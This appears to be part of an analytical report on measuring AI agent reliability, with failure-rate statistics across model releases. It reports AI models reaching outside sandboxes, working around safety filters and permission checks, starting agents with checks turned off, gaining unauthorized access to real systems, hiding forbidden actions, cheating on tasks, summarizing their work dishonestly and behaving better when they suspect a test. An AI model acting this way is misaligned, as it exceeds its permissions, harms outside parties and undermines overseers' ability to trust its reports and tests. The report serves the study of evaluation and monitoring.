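Misaligned use halved between June and early September, then fell at least another eightfold with the next release. This sudden drop looks more like the effect of a new method than of steady debugging. Anthropic isn't sure of the cause but suspects training the models to respect boundaries contributed.

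The change from 3.3% to 3.1% doesn't show that progress has stopped. If each model faced 1,700 independent scenarios, the two rates correspond to about 56 and 53 cases, and the 95% interval for the change runs from a 35% fall to a 37% rise. But the scenarios share 26 sandboxes, so they are not fully independent. Even a correlation of 0.05 between scenarios in the same sandbox would widen the interval to between a 57% fall and a doubling. The releases were less than two months apart, and even a developer cutting its rate tenfold every year would expect a fall of only about a quarter in that time, which this test is too small to detect.

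Part of the remaining 3% may come from how the test defines a failure, since people might disagree about whether the agent had permission in some scenarios. The newest models still reached outside the sandbox, or tried to, in 21% to 32% of scenarios (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox*). The same models therefore have a failure rate of about a quarter, 3% or 1%, depending on what counts as a failure.

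If there is a floor, it applies only to training. O’Rahilly and Kaviani found that describing the sandbox and its rules to the model cut attempts to reach outside it by up to 96%. They also gave models a tool for reporting weaknesses and had an automatic check review actions before they ran. 杨 reports that with all three measures, misaligned use fell to zero in five models and to 0.1% in Mythos 5, which gained 2.4 nines without retraining. The result may somewhat overstate the benefit, since Anthropic had used the same test to tune the automatic check. By the rule of three, no failures in 1,700 scenarios shows only that the rate is below about one in 570.

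### Gains and setbacks on other tests

Two other kinds of misbehavior show a similar drop. *Section 4a*, part of an online summary of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, reports how often models took illegitimate shortcuts in desktop computer tasks after being told not to. The rate was 31.6% for Opus 4.6 and 3.8% for Mythos Preview, a gain of 0.9 nines. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026) reports how often models summarized their own coding work dishonestly. The rate was 65.2% for Sonnet 4.6 and 4.6% for Fable 5, a gain of 1.2 nines.

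All these series begin in the tens of percent and end between about 1% and 5%, so they are evidence about the first nine of reliability but not later ones. The typical gain is probably smaller than in these series, because companies and commentators tend to highlight the largest improvements.

Gaining one nine on a single test does not mean gaining one nine overall, because newer models did worse on other measures. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 describes an automated audit in which an AI investigator puts the model through a wide range of situations. The model misbehaved less than Mythos 5 but slightly more than Opus 5. It was less likely to ignore explicit limits or falsely claim to have finished a task, but more willing to cooperate with misuse than Opus 5. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, that model handled conversations about biological weapons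 better than Opus 5 did, but handled conversations about surveillance worse. As an agent, it also refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison.

The audits are also too small to measure the later nines of reliability. The Mythos Preview audit had 2,300 sessions in about 1,150 scenarios. Even if all the sessions had been independent and free of failures, they would have shown only that the failure rate was below about one in 770.

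A lower failure rate does not guarantee a lower residual risk. *Overview*, from the same summary of the Mythos Preview card, notes Anthropic's argument that a more capable model does more harm when it misbehaves. In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after recent incidents. It kept the higher estimate for Mythos 5.1, although that model had done better than Mythos 5 in the audit.

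### Whether reliability has kept pace with capability

Independent researchers found much slower progress when they measured reliability more broadly. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* compares 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The researchers ran each model five times on 165 research and browsing tasks and on 26 customer service tasks. They scored whether repeated runs gave the same result, whether rewording or technical faults hurt performance, and whether the model's stated confidence matched its results. Over 24 months, accuracy rose substantially, but the combined reliability score rose only slightly. Reliability improved moderately on customer service and barely on the other tasks.

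Part of this gap comes from how they measure consistency. If a model succeeds on a task in a fraction p of runs, its consistency is (2p − 1)². A model that always fails scores 1, one that succeeds half the time scores 0, and one that succeeds 90% of the time scores 0.64. If a model goes from always failing a task to solving it half the time, it becomes more capable, but its consistency falls from 1 to 0. Users can't rely on an agent that succeeds only half the time, but the lower score doesn't mean that the model fails more often.

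Compliance with rules improved much more than consistency. The newest models had markedly fewer violations in the customer service tasks, such as changing a booking without authorization, and most violations were of low or moderate severity. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common. The researchers suggest that developers had deliberately trained for this kind of safety and focused less on consistency. Since each model had only 130 customer service runs, even zero observed violations would be compatible with a true rate as high as about one in 43. A language model judged the violations, which adds some grading error.

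The answer therefore depends on the type of failure. Agents' reliability has improved more slowly than their capabilities, but they now break explicit rules less often in tests.

### Models that suspect a test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization, tested a version of Mythos 5.2 before its release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it would misbehave.

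A model that suspects a test may still behave as it would in real use. But if it behaves better, the tested failure rate is too low. Let a be the share of test cases in which the model suspects a test, s its failure rate in those cases, and u its failure rate in the others. Then

tested rate = a·s + (1 − a)·u

If the model never suspects a test in real use, its failure rate there is u. In the worst case, a suspicious model never fails, so s is zero and

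rate in real use = tested rate / (1 − a)

If a model suspects a test in 96% of its test outputs, its failure rate in real use could be 25 times the tested rate, a loss of 1.4 nines of reliability. Among 3,000 clean outputs, only 120 would come from a model that did not suspect a test. Applied to those 120, the rule of three would put the failure rate below one in 40 instead of one in 1,000.

Newer models can seem better behaved in tests only because they more often suspect that they are being tested. Suppose each new model fails 10% of the time when it doesn't suspect a test and never when it does. If the share of test cases that models suspect rises from 30% to 96%, the failure rate in tests falls from 7% to 0.4%, but users see no improvement.

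It is less clear how much suspicion changes behavior. Anthropic examines the internal states of its models for signs that awareness of a test influenced a choice. It found such signs in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). Using 43% instead of 96% lowers the worst-case factor from 25 to 1.8. But cheema points out that Anthropic barely estimates whether awareness makes the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

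Evaluation awareness may also be most common in the tests that matter most. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts, and more often in scenarios about resisting shutdown or working with great autonomy. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges that evaluation awareness may be more widespread than the company believes.

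*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small outside experiment that measured the effect directly. The researcher gave models a task with a tempting way to cheat, with and without a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the sentence and 7% with it. For Fable 5.1, the figures were 57% and 53%. Fable 5.2 is the same model as Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*).

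The experiment took only a few days, and peralice calls the findings tentative. Across a larger set of such traps, Fable 5.2 cheated about a third as often as Opus 5.5. But it seemed to lie, overstate its results and exploit weak graders about as often as Opus 5.5. Some of its improvement may therefore come from recognizing traps.

A model can also behave worse when it believes it is being tested. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. A model that thinks its targets are imaginary may do things it would avoid in real use. A developer who doesn't know whether this effect is larger than the opposite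 one can't correct the rate measured in tests by multiplying it by a fixed factor.

### What tests built from real traffic can repair

Developers can make tests harder for a model to recognize by building them from real traffic. With users' permission, they can take conversations with an earlier model and have the new one write the next reply. Different kinds of prompts then appear in roughly the same proportions as in actual use. The choice of prompts can change the result considerably. In the anti-scheming study, training helped much less on prompts that resembled ordinary chats than on constructed scenarios.

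Real prompts don't make rare failures easier to find, and they are harder to reuse when testing agents. To replay an agent's task, the developer has to simulate the files, websites and people the agent dealt with, and a flaw in the simulation can reveal that it is a test. Old traffic also contains only what people asked of the old model. If people trust its successor with longer tasks and more permissions, the most dangerous situations may be missing from that traffic.

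### Failure rates in real use

Anthropic has published a few rates from actual use. While monitoring Mythos 5.1 inside the company, it found that the model sometimes worked around safety filters or faulty permission checks, or started other agents with such checks turned off. It reports that this happened in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, and that the model was trying to finish the user's task rather than pursue a goal of its own.

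The same model's rate of misaligned use in the weakened sandboxes was 12.7%, at least 1,270 times as high. Both figures can be right, because every sandbox scenario contains a temptation, while most ordinary work does not, and the two counts cover different behavior. The units probably differ too. If a completion is one response and an agent needs 200 responses for a task, a rate of 0.01% per completion could mean that up to 2% of tasks contain a failure.

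*The Myth, The Model, The Sandwich* reports that in fewer than 0.001% of interactions in an earlier internal record, versions of Mythos Preview took actions they seemed to know were forbidden and then tried to hide them. Anthropic warned in the *claude mythos preview system card* that the rate could be higher in other kinds of use, particularly where a cover-up is a more obvious option. This figure isn't comparable to the one for Mythos 5.1, which measures a different failure.

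Unusual conditions can produce far higher rates. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a security test in which Mythos 5 had internet access and ran without its usual safeguards against cyberattacks. The model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organizations. That is 21%, with a 95% interval from about 10% to 36%. A rate measured in an engineer's daily work would have predicted this poorly.

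Any failure rate measured in real use also depends on what share of failures the monitor catches. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than AISI researchers had expected. If a monitor catches 80% of failures in one model and 40% in the next, the recorded rate halves even if the true rate stays the same.

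### Incidents without exposure

By October 16, 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases in which its agents misbehaved, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026). The cases show engineers what can go wrong, but estimating how often it does would also require the number of tasks the agents performed.

The dates are also weak evidence of a trend. The cluster in May and June could mean that OpenAI's agents were worse then, that more people were using them, that the company searched those months more thoroughly, or that incidents are published after a delay. If OpenAI published twice as many cases next year while use grew tenfold, published cases per task would fall by 80%.

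Even when the number of transcripts searched is known, a failure rate can mislead if most of them had no chance of producing the failure. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three of its four cybersecurity incidents after searching about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought Claude might have had internet access, a rate of one in 47,000. It later found the fourth in transcripts the first search had left out, then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no more cases as serious. Four in 481 million is a rate of one in 120 million, more than 2,500 times lower than the first, although the two rates describe almost the same events. The first rate is closer to the risk of running a security test with a faulty sandbox, while the second mostly reflects how many other transcripts Anthropic included.

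The wider search also relied on an initial scan for signs of internet access, which passed 9.2 million transcripts to Claude for review. The scan caught all four known incidents, but a scan that catches only about half of such cases could also have caught all four.

Pan and colleagues recommend using incident reports that lack exposure data only to classify causes, not to calculate rates. They want public registries to include the number of systems in use, the hours agents spend on tasks, or the number of tool calls agents make. These figures would be similar to the mileage in California's self-driving reports. Such records would also need to identify the exact version of the model, its tools and its permissions.

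The registries would also need a common definition of a failure. Pan and colleagues distinguish faults in a component, in the agent's cycle of planning and acting, in its conduct, and in the oversight around it. If an agent escapes a badly configured test and affects outside systems, the event involves all four kinds of fault, so one company might record one incident and another several.

With such records, even a few incidents could support a useful estimate. Suppose a company's agents complete 100 million tasks, the company reviews a random tenth of them, and its monitor catches half the failures in the tasks reviewed. If it finds 19 failures, the estimated failure rate is 19 in five million, or about one in 260,000, with a 95% interval from about one in 440,000 to one in 170,000. The company would have to measure the monitor's detection rate separately, for example by planting known failures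 among the tasks it reviews. The planted failures would have to resemble the ones it has not yet found.
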